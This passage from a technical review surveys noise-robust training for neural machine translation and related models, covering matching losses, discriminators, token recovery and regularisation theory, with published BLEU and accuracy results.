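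The model wrote whole words, producing "the" as a single token, whereas Zhuo and colleagues had expected it to copy the text one character at a time and skip the noise. They therefore suspect that it recovers much of the meaning before it writes anything. This resembles the repair that Issam and colleagues observed in translation encoders trained without a correction loss. Issam and colleagues traced part of that repair to particular attention heads, the components that determine which other words contribute to a vector. Models fine-tuned on noisy sentences relied more on these heads.

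## Making clean and corrupted inputs encode alike

Unlike a recovery loss, a matching loss has no right answer to predict. It pushes the model's vectors or outputs for the clean and damaged versions of an input together, whatever they contain. Its simplest form is a squared distance,

L_match = ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖²

where h(x) and h(x̃) are the encoder's vectors for the clean sentence and the damaged one.

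### What a matching loss leaves open

Suppose a program replaces "closed" with "piano" in "The old bridge closed after the heavy rain". The encoder can encode the clean and corrupted sentences alike either by inferring from context that the verb was probably something like "closed" or by leaving the verb out of both encodings. The matching loss is zero in both cases. In the extreme case, known as collapse, the encoder gives every sentence the same vector, and the loss is zero for the whole training set. Token recovery rules this out, because a classifier cannot use a constant vector to determine whether the original word was "closed" or "bridge".

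Methods that learn from unlabelled data need a safeguard against encoding every input as the same vector. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) requires the product f(x)f(x)ᵀ of each output vector with itself, averaged over the data, to equal the identity matrix. Each coordinate then has to carry something that the others don't, which rules out a constant vector. The paper proves for linear models that matching copes better than reconstruction when the irrelevant variation in the data is strong, and worse when it is weak. In its image tests, the accuracy of a reconstruction method fell by 25.1% between the mildest and the most severe corruption, while that of two matching methods fell by 10.5% and 12.4%. These results don't carry over directly to translation, because the reconstruction target in the paper's theory contains the irrelevant noise, whereas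 a recovery loss for text has the clean sentence as its target.

In an encoder-decoder model, the translation loss already discourages the encoder from mapping every input to the same vector, since no decoder could translate from that vector. But the translation loss preserves information only to the extent that it outweighs the matching loss.

### A discriminator that looks for damage

Cheng and colleagues made the encoder compete with a discriminator, a small network that reads the encoder's vectors and estimates the probability D that they come from a clean sentence. The discriminator's loss is

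L_inv = −log D(h(x)) − log(1 − D(h(x̃)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it, by reversing the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder. Token Drop, in contrast, trains the encoder to lower its detection loss. The model also learns to translate both the clean and the damaged sentence, which prevents collapse. The three losses have equal weight.

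The program replaces a fifth of the words in a sentence, with a minimum of one. Nearly all the replacements must be unrelated to the original words, although the program is meant to favour similar ones. It chooses each replacement with a probability proportional to e raised to the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original word's. A perfect match is therefore only 2.7 times as likely as any one word with no similarity, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of such words.

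An ablation on the clean Chinese-English validation set includes corruption alone:

| Training losses | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Translating clean sentences | 41.38 |
| Translating clean sentences + discriminator | 41.91 |
| Translating damaged sentences | 42.20 |
| Translating both | 42.93 |
| Translating both + discriminator | 43.57 |

Adding corrupted sentences raises the score by 1.55 points, and the discriminator adds another 0.64. The corrupted sentences therefore account for 71% of the total gain, the same share as in Token Drop's Chinese-English test.

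The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs 50%. This is too little evidence for Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder treats clean and damaged sentences almost the same, because the discriminator classifies each encoding separately and never compares a damaged sentence with its original. If the program changes "closed" to "opened" in a sentence about a bridge, the encoder can produce vectors that look clean but represent the bridge as opened. Only the translation loss trains the model to recover the right meaning from the damaged sentence.

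Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that adds a little random noise to every word embedding instead of replacing words. They tested both versions on sentences with five changes each.

| Training | Clean | 5 swaps | 5 replacements | 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.38 | 32.96 | 21.03 | 28.65 |
| Word replacement + discriminator | 43.57 | 36.16 | 30.42 | 31.77 |
| Embedding noise + discriminator | 44.44 | 35.81 | 24.57 | 30.90 |

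The model with embedding noise loses about as many points as the plain one on all three kinds of damage, so although it translates better, it is hardly more robust. The model trained on replaced words is clearly more robust to them, losing 13.2 points instead of 20.4, but it loses only about a point less on swaps and deletions. A model trained on replaced words without the discriminator might do as well, but the noise tests don't include one.

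These were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer has since displaced them. On English-German, the plain model scored 24.06 BLEU and the two versions scored about 1.1 and 1.2 points higher, still well below the 28.40 that Vaswani and colleagues had reported for the Transformer. Training was also rather unstable. The models started from a trained translation system, and their BLEU fell by up to 7 points before it recovered.

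### Restoring vectors inside the model

*Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations* (Xu, Aw and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called context-enhanced reconstruction, which reconstructs vectors rather than words. The method replaces 10% of the source words with made-up words, drawn from 10,000 extra vocabulary entries whose embeddings are initially random. Made-up words avoid the distortion that misplaced real words would cause in what the model learns about those words. In the decoder, the method replaces 10% of the word embeddings, each with the average embedding of the three most similar words.

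Self-attention, the part of each layer that mixes information between positions, spreads the effect of a made-up word to its neighbours. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small network to each layer, the noise adaptation layer (NAL), which learns to turn the disturbed self-attention output c̃_l at layer l back into the clean output c_l:

L_NAL = Σ_l ‖c_l − NAL(c̃_l)‖²

The encoder and the decoder each have such a loss, with a weight of 1. The translation loss again prevents collapse, because the decoder still needs the information in the attention outputs.

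During training, the model uses the restored vectors only to compute this loss and passes the disturbed ones to the next layer. At test time, it passes on the restored vectors instead. This raised BLEU by 1.19 on a test set of Chinese social media posts, which is surprising because the later layers were never trained on restored vectors.

When Xu and colleagues removed the extra network and directly trained the attention outputs for clean and disturbed inputs to be similar, the gain over the plain model shrank by at least 0.4 points. Replacing the network with the discriminator of Cheng and colleagues also gave smaller gains. A separate network may help because it can remove the damage while self-attention keeps the details of the input.

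The full method raised the Chinese-English average from 45.00 to 46.01 on news and from 22.41 to 24.04 on social media. Applying it only to the encoder gave 45.38 and 23.81. The encoder thus accounts for most of the improvement on noisy posts, while the decoder adds more on clean news. On two French-English sets of Reddit posts, the full method added 1.3 and 1.1 points.

These gains include the effect of the corruption. Xu and colleagues show the results of noise insertion only in a bar chart, where made-up words help about twice as much as other kinds of noise, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the matching loss. The models also trained for longer than the plain Transformer, because they started from its finished version. For the social media data, the researchers report the best test scores without using a development set, which tends to inflate them. With a much stronger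 Chinese-English system, trained on 25 million sentence pairs, ordinary fine-tuning on 125,000 social media examples raised the score from 39.01 to 40.56. Adding the whole method, including the corruption, raised it by another 0.26.

### Matching the outputs

Gao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Bi-SimCut*, match the decoder's predictions and leave the encoder's vectors free. Their loss, SimCut, uses a second copy of each sentence pair in which a program has set about 5% of the word embeddings to zero, in both the source and the decoder's input:

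L = −log P(y|x) + α · KL(P(·|x, y) ‖ P(·|x_cut, y_cut))

The KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities p and q by summing p · log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero when they are equal. The damaged copy has no translation loss of its own, so the model learns to handle it only by matching its prediction for the clean copy. An α of 3 worked best in their tests.

Suppose the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the damaged one, with all other words treated as a single alternative. The translation loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With the divergence weighted by 3, the total is about 0.78. The total falls to 0.11 if the model learns to give the word 0.9 on the damaged input as well. But it also falls to 0.51 if the model becomes less certain on the clean input and gives the word 0.6 on both. The matching term can therefore reward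 the model for ignoring evidence in the clean input, though the translation term limits how far this can go.

Training could prevent the model from becoming less confident on clean inputs by treating the clean prediction as a fixed target. When Gao and colleagues did this, the German-English score fell from 37.81 to 36.91 and the English-German score from 30.98 to 30.29. Some loss of confidence may be useful because a model easily memorises its examples when it has only 160,000 training pairs.

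They also tested German-English translation with random words replacing some source words. The comparison includes two kinds of corruption alone and R-Drop, which matches two predictions for the same clean sentence. These predictions differ only because dropout switches off random parts of the network.

| Training | Clean BLEU | BLEU with 10% replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 34.99 | 25.70 | 9.29 |
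| Word dropout | 35.65 | 26.46 | 9.19 |
| Uniform replacement | 35.67 | 27.24 | 8.43 |
| R-Drop | 37.30 | 27.19 | 10.11 |
| SimCut | 37.81 | 27.93 | 9.88 |

SimCut beats word dropout, its closest control, by 2.16 points on clean text, a much larger margin than any recovery loss achieved on clean translation tests. But R-Drop achieves most of this gain without corrupting the input, so little of the benefit comes from repairing corrupted words. Under noise, SimCut's score drops slightly more than the plain model's, though both lose about 26% of their clean score. The model trained on uniform replacement, the same noise used in the test, has the smallest drop.

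The gain on clean text also appears with a pretrained model and with a large training set. SimCut raised the German-English score of mBART, a multilingual version of BART, from 38.5 to 39.3. With 20 million Chinese-English pairs, it raised a Transformer's score from 25.53 to 26.86. However, SimCut takes longer to train. In the small German-English experiment, the plain model reached its best recorded validation score after 150 minutes, while SimCut was still improving after 1,500.

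### Four treatments of the same typos

The comparisons so far differ in their noise, languages and models. *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Passban, Saladi and Liu, 2020) used the same typos to compare a matching loss, training on corrupted inputs alone, and two ways of writing corrections. The models were Transformers with eight encoder and four decoder layers, trained on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and tested in both directions.

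The typos come from the lists of real misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk used. In training, a program misspells one word in each of half the sentences. For example, it changes "anderen" to "andare" in the German sentence "alle anderen waren anderer meinung" (all the others were of a different opinion). In testing, it misspells far more words: 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the total.

1. **Fine-tuning on noise** is corruption alone. An already trained model sees the misspelt sentence and learns to produce the usual translation.
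2. **Target-augmented fine-tuning** appends the correct source word to the translation, so the model learns to write "all of the others were of a different opinion . anderen". At test time it stops after the translation.
3. **Controlled denoising** is the matching loss. A second encoder, trained on clean text and then frozen, reads the correct sentence while the main encoder reads the misspelt one. The loss is 0.75 times the translation loss plus 0.25 times the mean squared difference between the two encoders' summary vectors.
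4. **Dual-channel decoding** splits the last decoder layer in two. One part writes the translation and the other writes the correct forms of the misspelt words, with loss weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After training, the correction part can be discarded.

Controlled denoising compares summary vectors because the typo changes the number of tokens in the sentence. The model splits "andare" into "and" and "are", which gives the corrupted sentence one more vector than the clean one, so comparing the vectors position by position would be meaningless. Each encoder reads an extra token whose output represents the whole sentence. The frozen encoder keeps the main encoder from giving every sentence the same summary, because the main encoder has to reproduce the frozen encoder's summaries, which differ from sentence to sentence.

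The decoder never receives the summary vector, so the matching loss can improve translation only through the encoder weights, which also produce the vectors the decoder does receive. It is also unclear what would make the frozen encoder's summary informative, since the translation loss that trained this encoder doesn't depend on that summary.

The table gives BLEU for English-German with subword fragments as input.

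| Share of words misspelt | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 28.46 | 24.82 | 21.58 | 15.98 | 11.89 |
| Fine-tuning on noise | 28.80 | 27.95 | 27.01 | 24.60 | 21.84 |
| Target-augmented fine-tuning | 28.96 | 28.03 | 26.65 | 24.02 | 21.16 |
| Controlled denoising | 29.49 | 28.51 | 27.68 | 25.27 | 22.63 |
| Dual-channel decoding | 28.91 | 28.02 | 26.89 | 24.37 | 21.47 |

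Matching the encodings of clean and corrupted inputs beats fine-tuning alone at every noise level, by 0.56 to 0.79 points. Most of that advantage also appears on clean text, so matching does little to reduce the drop caused by noise. At 30% noise, controlled denoising gains 10.74 points over the untreated model, and fine-tuning alone gains 9.95.

Passban and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole words and with single characters as input, and in the other direction. The next table shows how far each method scores above or below fine-tuning on noise, averaged over the five noise levels.

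| Input and direction | Target-augmented | Controlled denoising | Dual-channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords, English-German | −0.28 | +0.68 | −0.11 |
| Subwords, German-English | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Words, English-German | −0.13 | −0.58 | +0.14 |
| Words, German-English | +0.05 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| Characters, English-German | −0.48 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Characters, German-English | +0.22 | −0.07 | +0.34 |

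The matching loss has an average effect of zero over all 30 comparisons. It improves results with subwords, but worse results with whole words nearly cancel that gain. With whole words at 20% noise, it falls 1.23 points behind fine-tuning. The two correction methods average −0.07 and +0.09. Passban and colleagues find no clear winner among their methods, and they report no repeated runs, so even the gain of 0.68 is uncertain.

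The German-English results could hardly have shown a difference between the methods. With subwords, the fine-tuned German-English model scored less than a point lower with 30% of words misspelt than on clean text, while the English-German model scored seven points lower. The German list of misspellings was short, and the model could probably memorise most of it during fine-tuning, which left very little for an extra loss term to improve.

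Later systems have kept the frozen target. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024) introduced an English encoder trained to place non-standard sentences close to their standard versions. In *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling* (2025), a character-based encoder learns to match the single vector that a frozen encoder gives each sentence. Its training inputs include added errors like those speech recognisers make. Translation in this system depends on the matched vector itself, which avoids the weak link in controlled denoising.

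### Can a matching loss replace a denoiser?

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, tested this on images. They first trained a denoiser on noisy images and used it to make cleaned copies. They then trained an image encoder on the cleaned copies, and after that on the noisy originals. In another version, they also kept a frozen copy of the encoder from the cleaned stage as a teacher. They added a loss that pushed the encoder's outputs for each noisy image towards the teacher's outputs for the cleaned copy. The table gives classification accuracy on very noisy images from 100 object categories.

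| Training | 200 epochs | 500 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Clean images, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 35.8% | 52.7% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Cleaned, then noisy | 47.9% | 54.7% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| Cleaned, then noisy + matching | 54.6% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| Cleaned only, denoiser kept for noisy tests | 57.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 56.7% |

After long training, the encoder alone does almost as well on noisy images as the pipeline with a denoiser, and better on clean images. Lu and colleagues suggest that the denoiser removes useful detail along with the noise. Training still requires the denoiser to make the cleaned copies. The matching loss adds 6.7 points after 200 epochs but only 0.6 after 1,000, so it mostly speeds up what the encoder would have learned from the noisy images anyway. These encoders had no decoder or labels at this stage, so the size of the effect may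 differ in translation.

The teacher also has to start from the same weights as the encoder it guides. Lu and colleagues found that a different teacher, trained on the same cleaned images, did not meaningfully help. Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, and the distance between their outputs is then a poor measure of how much their encodings differ in content.

### Matching in language models

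Recent work applies matching losses to language models that change their answers because of irrelevant text in the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) matches the model's internal vectors for a prompt with and without such text. Matching at every token position made training diverge, so the method matches only the longest ending the two prompts share. Passban and colleagues solved the same alignment problem with a summary vector. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an implementation that computes the clean prompt's vectors first and holds them fixed, so only the altered prompt's vectors change.

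The robustness learned this way can be narrow. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* used a contrastive loss that pulled the encodings of clean sentences and their misspelt copies together and pushed those of different sentences apart to prevent collapse. Training on character noise helped only with character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against character noise equally well and also kept the model robust to word noise.

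Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four matching methods on two language models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". After training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The hints in training came before the answer options, and the effect was usually much smaller when they came after. The models could hardly have learned from this loss which hints to trust, because the clean prompt contains no hint and the easiest way to match it is to ignore every hint. With a typo, the clean sentence does contain the intended word, so an encoder that uses the remaining letters of "brige" can match the sentence with "bridge" better than one that ignores the word.

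## Why a recovery loss could regularise, and when it should not

Adding a recovery loss has usually improved scores by a few tenths of a point over corruption alone, occasionally by several points, and sometimes not at all. Theory partly explains this spread. Regularising a model means discouraging it from fitting accidents of its training set, such as a rare word that happened to appear beside one particular translation. Corrupting the input already does this, so the theory has to begin with the effect of corruption alone.

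### Corruption as a penalty

Take a linear model that predicts y as w·x and minimises the squared error. Add to each input an independent random error with mean zero and variance s². The prediction becomes w·x + w·e, where e is the vector of errors. When we square and average over e, the cross term disappears, which leaves

E[(w·(x + e) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + s² · ‖w‖²

Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights. If two inputs carry the same information, weights of ½ and ½ incur half the penalty of weights of 1 and 0, so training favours using both inputs.

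Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extends this to any smooth network. The penalty becomes

s² · Σ (∂y_k/∂x_i)²

averaged over the data, so it discourages outputs that change sharply when an input changes slightly. In the linear model each derivative is just a weight, which gives the earlier formula. Bishop's result needs small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to learn the average target for each input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the same derivation divides each squared derivative by y(1 − y), so a given sensitivity costs most where the output is close to 0 or 1.

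Token noise violates the first condition. Replacing "closed" with "piano" moves the embedding a long way, and the replacements don't average out to the original word. Still, some kinds of token noise have an exact penalty of their own. If a program sets each input of the linear model to zero with probability p, the expected loss is

((1 − p) · w·x − y)² + p(1 − p) · Σ w_i² x_i²

The penalty on each weight depends on the data as well as on the noise. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) also derives such a penalty for word noise in language models, by treating the noise as a form of dropout.

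Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, found a closer analogy for replaced words in older language models, which count word pairs. Suppose a program replaces the previous word a with probability γ and draws the replacement according to how often each word occurs in the text. A model that counts pairs in the noisy text then estimates the next word b as

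(1 − γ) · P(b|a) + γ · P(b)

This is interpolation, a classical method that mixes a specific estimate with a more general one. If "Dumpty" always follows "Humpty" in the clean text and γ is 0.1, the noisy estimate is about 0.9.

The result depends on how the program draws replacements. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) shows that noise in the context reproduces classical smoothing only in select cases. With uniform replacement from a vocabulary of V words, the weight on the general estimate P(b) is no longer γ. For a word that occurs c times in a text of n words, it is

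(γn/V) / ((1 − γ)c + γn/V)

With 5 million words of text, a vocabulary of 30,000 and a γ of 0.1, the program inserts each word about 17 times. The weight is then 0.79 for a word that originally occurred 5 times and under 0.001 for one that occurred 50,000 times. Most rare words in the noisy text are replacements, so a model that uses only word pairs learns to ignore them, which would make it worse at translating names. A Transformer can compare a rare word with the rest of the sentence, so the effect should be weaker.

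Xie and colleagues also tested their noise on English-German translation with 190,000 sentence pairs. Replacement by word frequency raised BLEU from 24.6 to 25.5. A refined scheme, which adapts the noise to how many different words precede and follow each word, reached 26.0. The refined scheme added 1.0 points when applied only to the target side and 0.2 when applied only to the source. The small source-side gain matches the ablation by Cheng, Jiang and Macherey.

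### What a recovery loss adds

With corruption alone, the encoder receives its training signal through the decoder. The signal reaches the vector at position i only to the extent that the decoder uses that vector. Token recovery sends a signal directly. If the classifier gives word v the probability q_v and has a column of weights u_v for it, the gradient of the loss at the encoder vector is

Σ q_v · u_v − u_original

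Training moves the vector against this gradient, towards the column for the original word and away from the average of the classifier's predictions. The signal is strong early in training, when the predictions are poor, and vanishes as the classifier's probability for the original word approaches one. This direct signal is likely to help most early on, because the decoder has not yet learned which encoder positions to attend to.

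The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true distribution of the original word given the damaged sentence. By Bayes' rule, each candidate's probability is proportional to how likely it is in the context, multiplied by how likely the program was to turn it into the word now in its place. Suppose the program replaces 10% of words with uniform draws from a vocabulary of 30,000 and produces "The old bridge piano after the heavy rain". If the rest of the sentence is intact, "piano" is more likely to be a replacement than the original whenever its probability in this context is below about 1 in 270,000 (0.1/30,000 divided by 0.9). The classifier then has to spread its probability over verbs that fit, such as "closed" and "collapsed", which requires the encoder to have learned which words occur together.

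For continuous inputs, there is an exact result about what denoising teaches. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, show that as Gaussian noise of variance s² becomes small, the best possible denoiser approaches

r(x) = x + s² · ∂log p(x)/∂x

where p is the density of the clean data. The correction points in the direction in which the data become more probable most quickly. For normally distributed data with mean zero and variance v, the exact answer is to multiply x by v/(v + s²). With an s² of 0.1, this shrinks an input with variance 4 by 2.4% and an input with variance 1 by 9.1%, because the same noise obscures more of the second. Alain and Bengio also show that the denoising loss equals ordinary reconstruction error plus s² times the squared derivatives of the reconstruction. This is Bishop's penalty again, with the input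 serving as its own target.

These formulas assume unlimited capacity and don't apply to words, which have no derivatives. Token recovery is broadly similar, though, because its optimum depends only on the distribution of the source text and not on the task. The loss can therefore add information, but it can also do harm.

The extra information can also help to choose between encoders that fit the training pairs equally well. Garg and Liang (2020), in *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning*, calculate how many labelled examples are enough to reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

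m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln|F| + ln|H_r| + ln(2/δ)]

F is the set of possible predictors on top of the encoder, and H_r is the set of encoders with a low auxiliary loss. Without that loss, the set of all encoders replaces H_r in the formula. This version assumes that both sets are finite, that some encoder solves both tasks perfectly and that there are enough unlabelled examples.

The number of labelled examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of possible encoders, so the auxiliary loss must rule out nearly all of them to help much. At an error of 1%, excluding 99% of the encoders reduces the requirement by only about 460 examples. Reducing it by 100,000 would mean shrinking the set by a factor of e^1000. That is conceivable for a network with millions of weights, but nobody can count a Transformer's encoders this way.

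Garg and Liang give a simple example of when a recovery loss should reduce the number of labelled examples needed. The main task is to add up all the inputs, and the auxiliary task is to predict a hidden input from the others. The encoder learns nothing from the auxiliary task if the inputs are independent, but if they are all equal, it learns to keep the one number required for the main task. In a simulation with data unusually well suited to the method, where the target depended on a few high-variance directions, a model with a reconstruction loss needed about 500 labelled examples to match a model trained without it on 10,000.

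### The bound for supervised autoencoders

In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White (2018) give a guarantee for learning a task and a reconstruction together. Their linear model maps an uncorrupted input x to a hidden vector Fx with fewer dimensions than x. One set of output weights, W_p, predicts the target from this vector, and another, W_r, reconstructs the input.

They prove that the model is uniformly stable. If we swap one of the t training examples for another and find the best encoder again, the prediction loss on a new example changes by at most β, with high probability. A small β means that the training error is a good guide to the error on new data. In the simplest case, their bound is

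β = 2 · a · r · n · σ_p · (σ_p + σ_r) / (c · t)

so β halves when the training set doubles. The constants come from six assumptions:

1. Inputs, targets and weights all have a limited size.
2. The reconstruction loss changes by at most σ_r times the change in the reconstruction.
3. The reconstruction loss curves upwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Squared error satisfies this and, for bounded values, the second assumption.
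4. When a change of encoder alters the prediction loss, it also alters the reconstruction. The change in the first is at most σ_p times the change in the second.
5. Some n training inputs are enough to build any new input as a weighted sum, with squared weights that add up to at most r. The simple formula above requires an exact match; the full version allows a small error.
6. Differences in reconstruction loss on those n inputs are at most a times the corresponding differences on the whole training set.

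The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Many different encoders can give the same predictions, so the prediction loss alone may let the encoder drift when one training example changes. The reconstruction loss limits this drift, provided that any drift that affects the predictions also affects the reconstruction. Le and colleagues can guarantee this when W_r has full rank, which requires the hidden vector to have no more dimensions than the data has independent directions.

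The bound gives little indication of whether recovery works better than corruption alone. An ordinary penalty on squared weights also gives a β proportional to 1/t, and in a linear model with squared loss, input noise already imposes such a penalty. Le and colleagues argue that reconstruction introduces less bias than the weight penalty because it doesn't shrink all the weights indiscriminately. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper was published, replied that the bound doesn't necessarily imply better performance, and that under mild conditions reconstruction might introduce more bias than the penalty. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a model that always outputs zero is perfectly stable.

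*Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) proves uniform stability for linear models that reconstruct the targets instead of the inputs, so this kind of guarantee is not specific to recovering the input.

In experiments by Le and colleagues, the reconstruction loss raised one type of model's accuracy on a small vowel-recognition data set from 75% to 92%, but the gains on two other data sets were much smaller. Their tests on greyscale photographs contradict their conclusion that the loss never harms performance. With small hidden layers, the model with the reconstruction loss did worse than the ordinary network. It caught up when the hidden layer was about half the size of the input, and with larger layers it was about two points better.

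### Two inputs and one hidden unit

A small example shows how a recovery loss can hurt a model with a narrow encoder. Let x1 and x2 be independent inputs with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. The task is to output x2. The encoder is linear and has one hidden unit, so it can pass on only one number. Separate output weights use that number to predict x2 for the task and to reconstruct both inputs for the recovery loss. Both losses are squared errors, and the recovery loss has weight λ.

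| Input noise | Encoder passes on | Task loss | Recovery loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x2 | 0 | 4 | 4λ |
| None | x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Variance 1 | x2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 + 4.5λ |
| Variance 1 | x1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 + 1.8λ |

Without noise, an encoder that passes on x2 solves the task perfectly but leaves all the variance of x1 unexplained. Passing on x1 instead makes the task impossible but reduces the recovery loss from 4 to 1. The total losses are equal when 4λ = 1 + λ, so once λ exceeds 1/3, the best encoder discards the only input the task needs. The switch is abrupt because the total loss for any mixture of x1 and x2 lies between the totals for the two pure encoders.

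With noise of variance 1 on both inputs, the best prediction of x2 from its noisy version leaves an error of 0.5, and the best prediction of x1 leaves an error of 0.8. The switch now comes at λ = 0.5/2.7, or about 0.19. For noise of variance s² the threshold is

λ = (4 + s²) / (12 + 15s²)

which falls towards 1/15 as the noise grows. Noise destroys proportionally more of the low-variance input, so the task has less to gain from keeping it.

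Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, solve the general linear problem without noise. As the reconstruction weight λ grows, the best encoder changes from the one that suits the task to the one that keeps the directions with the most variance. λ makes no difference only if the two encoders keep the same directions, and in photographs they often don't. A classifier trained on the high-variance part of small images, with 90% of the pixel variance, was 45% accurate, while one trained on a low-variance part with 20% of the variance was 55% accurate.

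A second hidden unit removes the conflict in the example, since the encoder can then pass on both inputs. But extra width can also remove the benefit. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, restate an earlier result that if the shared layer of a linear network has at least as many units as there are outputs to predict, the best joint solution is identical to learning each output separately. A Transformer encoder has hundreds of numbers for every token, so it is unlikely to drop an input entirely, as in the example. The linear result suggests that this width may also remove the benefit, though the result doesn't cover nonlinear networks or training that stops early.

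The choice of what to recover also matters. In the example, the recovery loss rewards the encoder for copying an input that it can see. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, compare this with masked prediction, which hides some of the inputs and scores only those. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and r is the direction that a one-unit linear encoder keeps, the two losses reward

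rᵀΣr for full reconstruction, and ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r for masked prediction

where ρ is the share of inputs hidden. Subtracting the diagonal removes each input's own variance and leaves only what the inputs have in common. Since x1 and x2 are independent, nothing remains, and masked prediction gives the encoder no reason to prefer x1. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that when some inputs are much noisier than others, masked prediction can find a shared signal that full reconstruction misses no matter how many examples per input it has.

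The theory favours Token Drop, which scores only the damaged tokens, over BLISS, which scores them all, though intact tokens add little to the loss. It also predicts that drawing a new mask each time an example appears in training works better than reusing one fixed mask. Belinkov and Bisk did the equivalent of reusing one mask, since they trained on a single noisy copy of their data.

### Is the recovery loss redundant?

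The obvious objection to recovery losses is that translating a damaged sentence correctly already requires the model to infer what was lost. In the limit, this is right. The program makes the damage from the source sentence alone, without looking at the translation, so

P(y|x̃) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x|x̃)

where the sum runs over all possible clean sentences x. A model that minimises the translation loss on damaged inputs perfectly has learned the left-hand side. It translates as if it had considered every possible original and weighted each by its probability. A recovery loss can't improve on that, and if the encoder is too small for both goals, it can only make the translation worse. Any benefit has to come from limited data or from the way training proceeds.

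Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, show that an auxiliary loss can help even when it leaves the best solution unchanged. One network learns two outputs from noisy labels that another network of the same design produces. For linear networks with a small learning rate, the error on the main task settles at

error = ε₀ · (1 − ρ² · β(1 − β)/(1 + β))

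Here ε₀ is the error without the auxiliary task, β is the auxiliary weight, and ρ is the correlation between the weights that the two tasks place on the hidden units. The best β is always about 0.41, which lowers the error by 17% when the tasks coincide and by 4% when ρ is 0.5. A β above 1 raises the error. The auxiliary task helps because a second noisy label partly averages out the noise in the first, though it also makes the training steps larger.

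Milanesio and colleagues find that an auxiliary task deserves more weight when its labels are less noisy. This favours recovery, because its labels are the original words and so are exact, whereas human translators often disagree. But ε₀ is proportional to the learning rate, so in the formula, halving that rate would reduce the error by more than any auxiliary task would. Most translation models already train with a falling learning rate.

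### Few training pairs

Limited data gives recovery losses a better chance. Liu and colleagues derive the exact error of a linear model that uses the same weights to predict a main and an auxiliary target. The auxiliary examples reduce the error that comes from having a small sample, but they also pull the weights towards the wrong task. If both targets are equally noisy, with noise variance σ², the auxiliary task helps only if

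λ < 2σ² · d / ((N − d − 1) · Δ²)

where d is the number of inputs, N the number of training examples and Δ² a measure of how far apart the two tasks are. With 100 inputs, a σ² of 1 and a Δ² of 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Training examples | Largest useful weight | Best weight | Reduction in avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10,100 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 100,100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1% |

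The useful weight falls to about a tenth when there is ten times as much data. A weight of 0.5 is ideal for the smallest set but harmful for the other two. This matters for comparisons that keep λ fixed while the training set size changes. But the model is far simpler than a translation system, and Secoco's results did not follow this pattern.

### Short outputs and heavy noise

How much the encoder learns about a lost word from the task alone depends on the output. A German translation of the bridge sentence almost certainly contains a word for "closed", but a summary may leave it out. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one word out of 30,000 can take up to 15 bits, so the encoder can learn very little about the lost word from the label.

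Recovery should therefore add the most new information when outputs are short or omit most of the input, but in these tasks most of the recovered information is also irrelevant, like x1 in the example. The loss helps only if predicting lost words requires something that the task also needs. For instance, predicting a lost word and judging whether a sentence is grammatical both require information about which words fit, such as "closed" rather than "closing" after "the old bridge". This is consistent with the large gain in grammaticality judgement from the detection loss of Zhong and colleagues. By contrast, the speech-correction model of Koch and colleagues already outputs the clean text, and the extra loss made it slightly worse.

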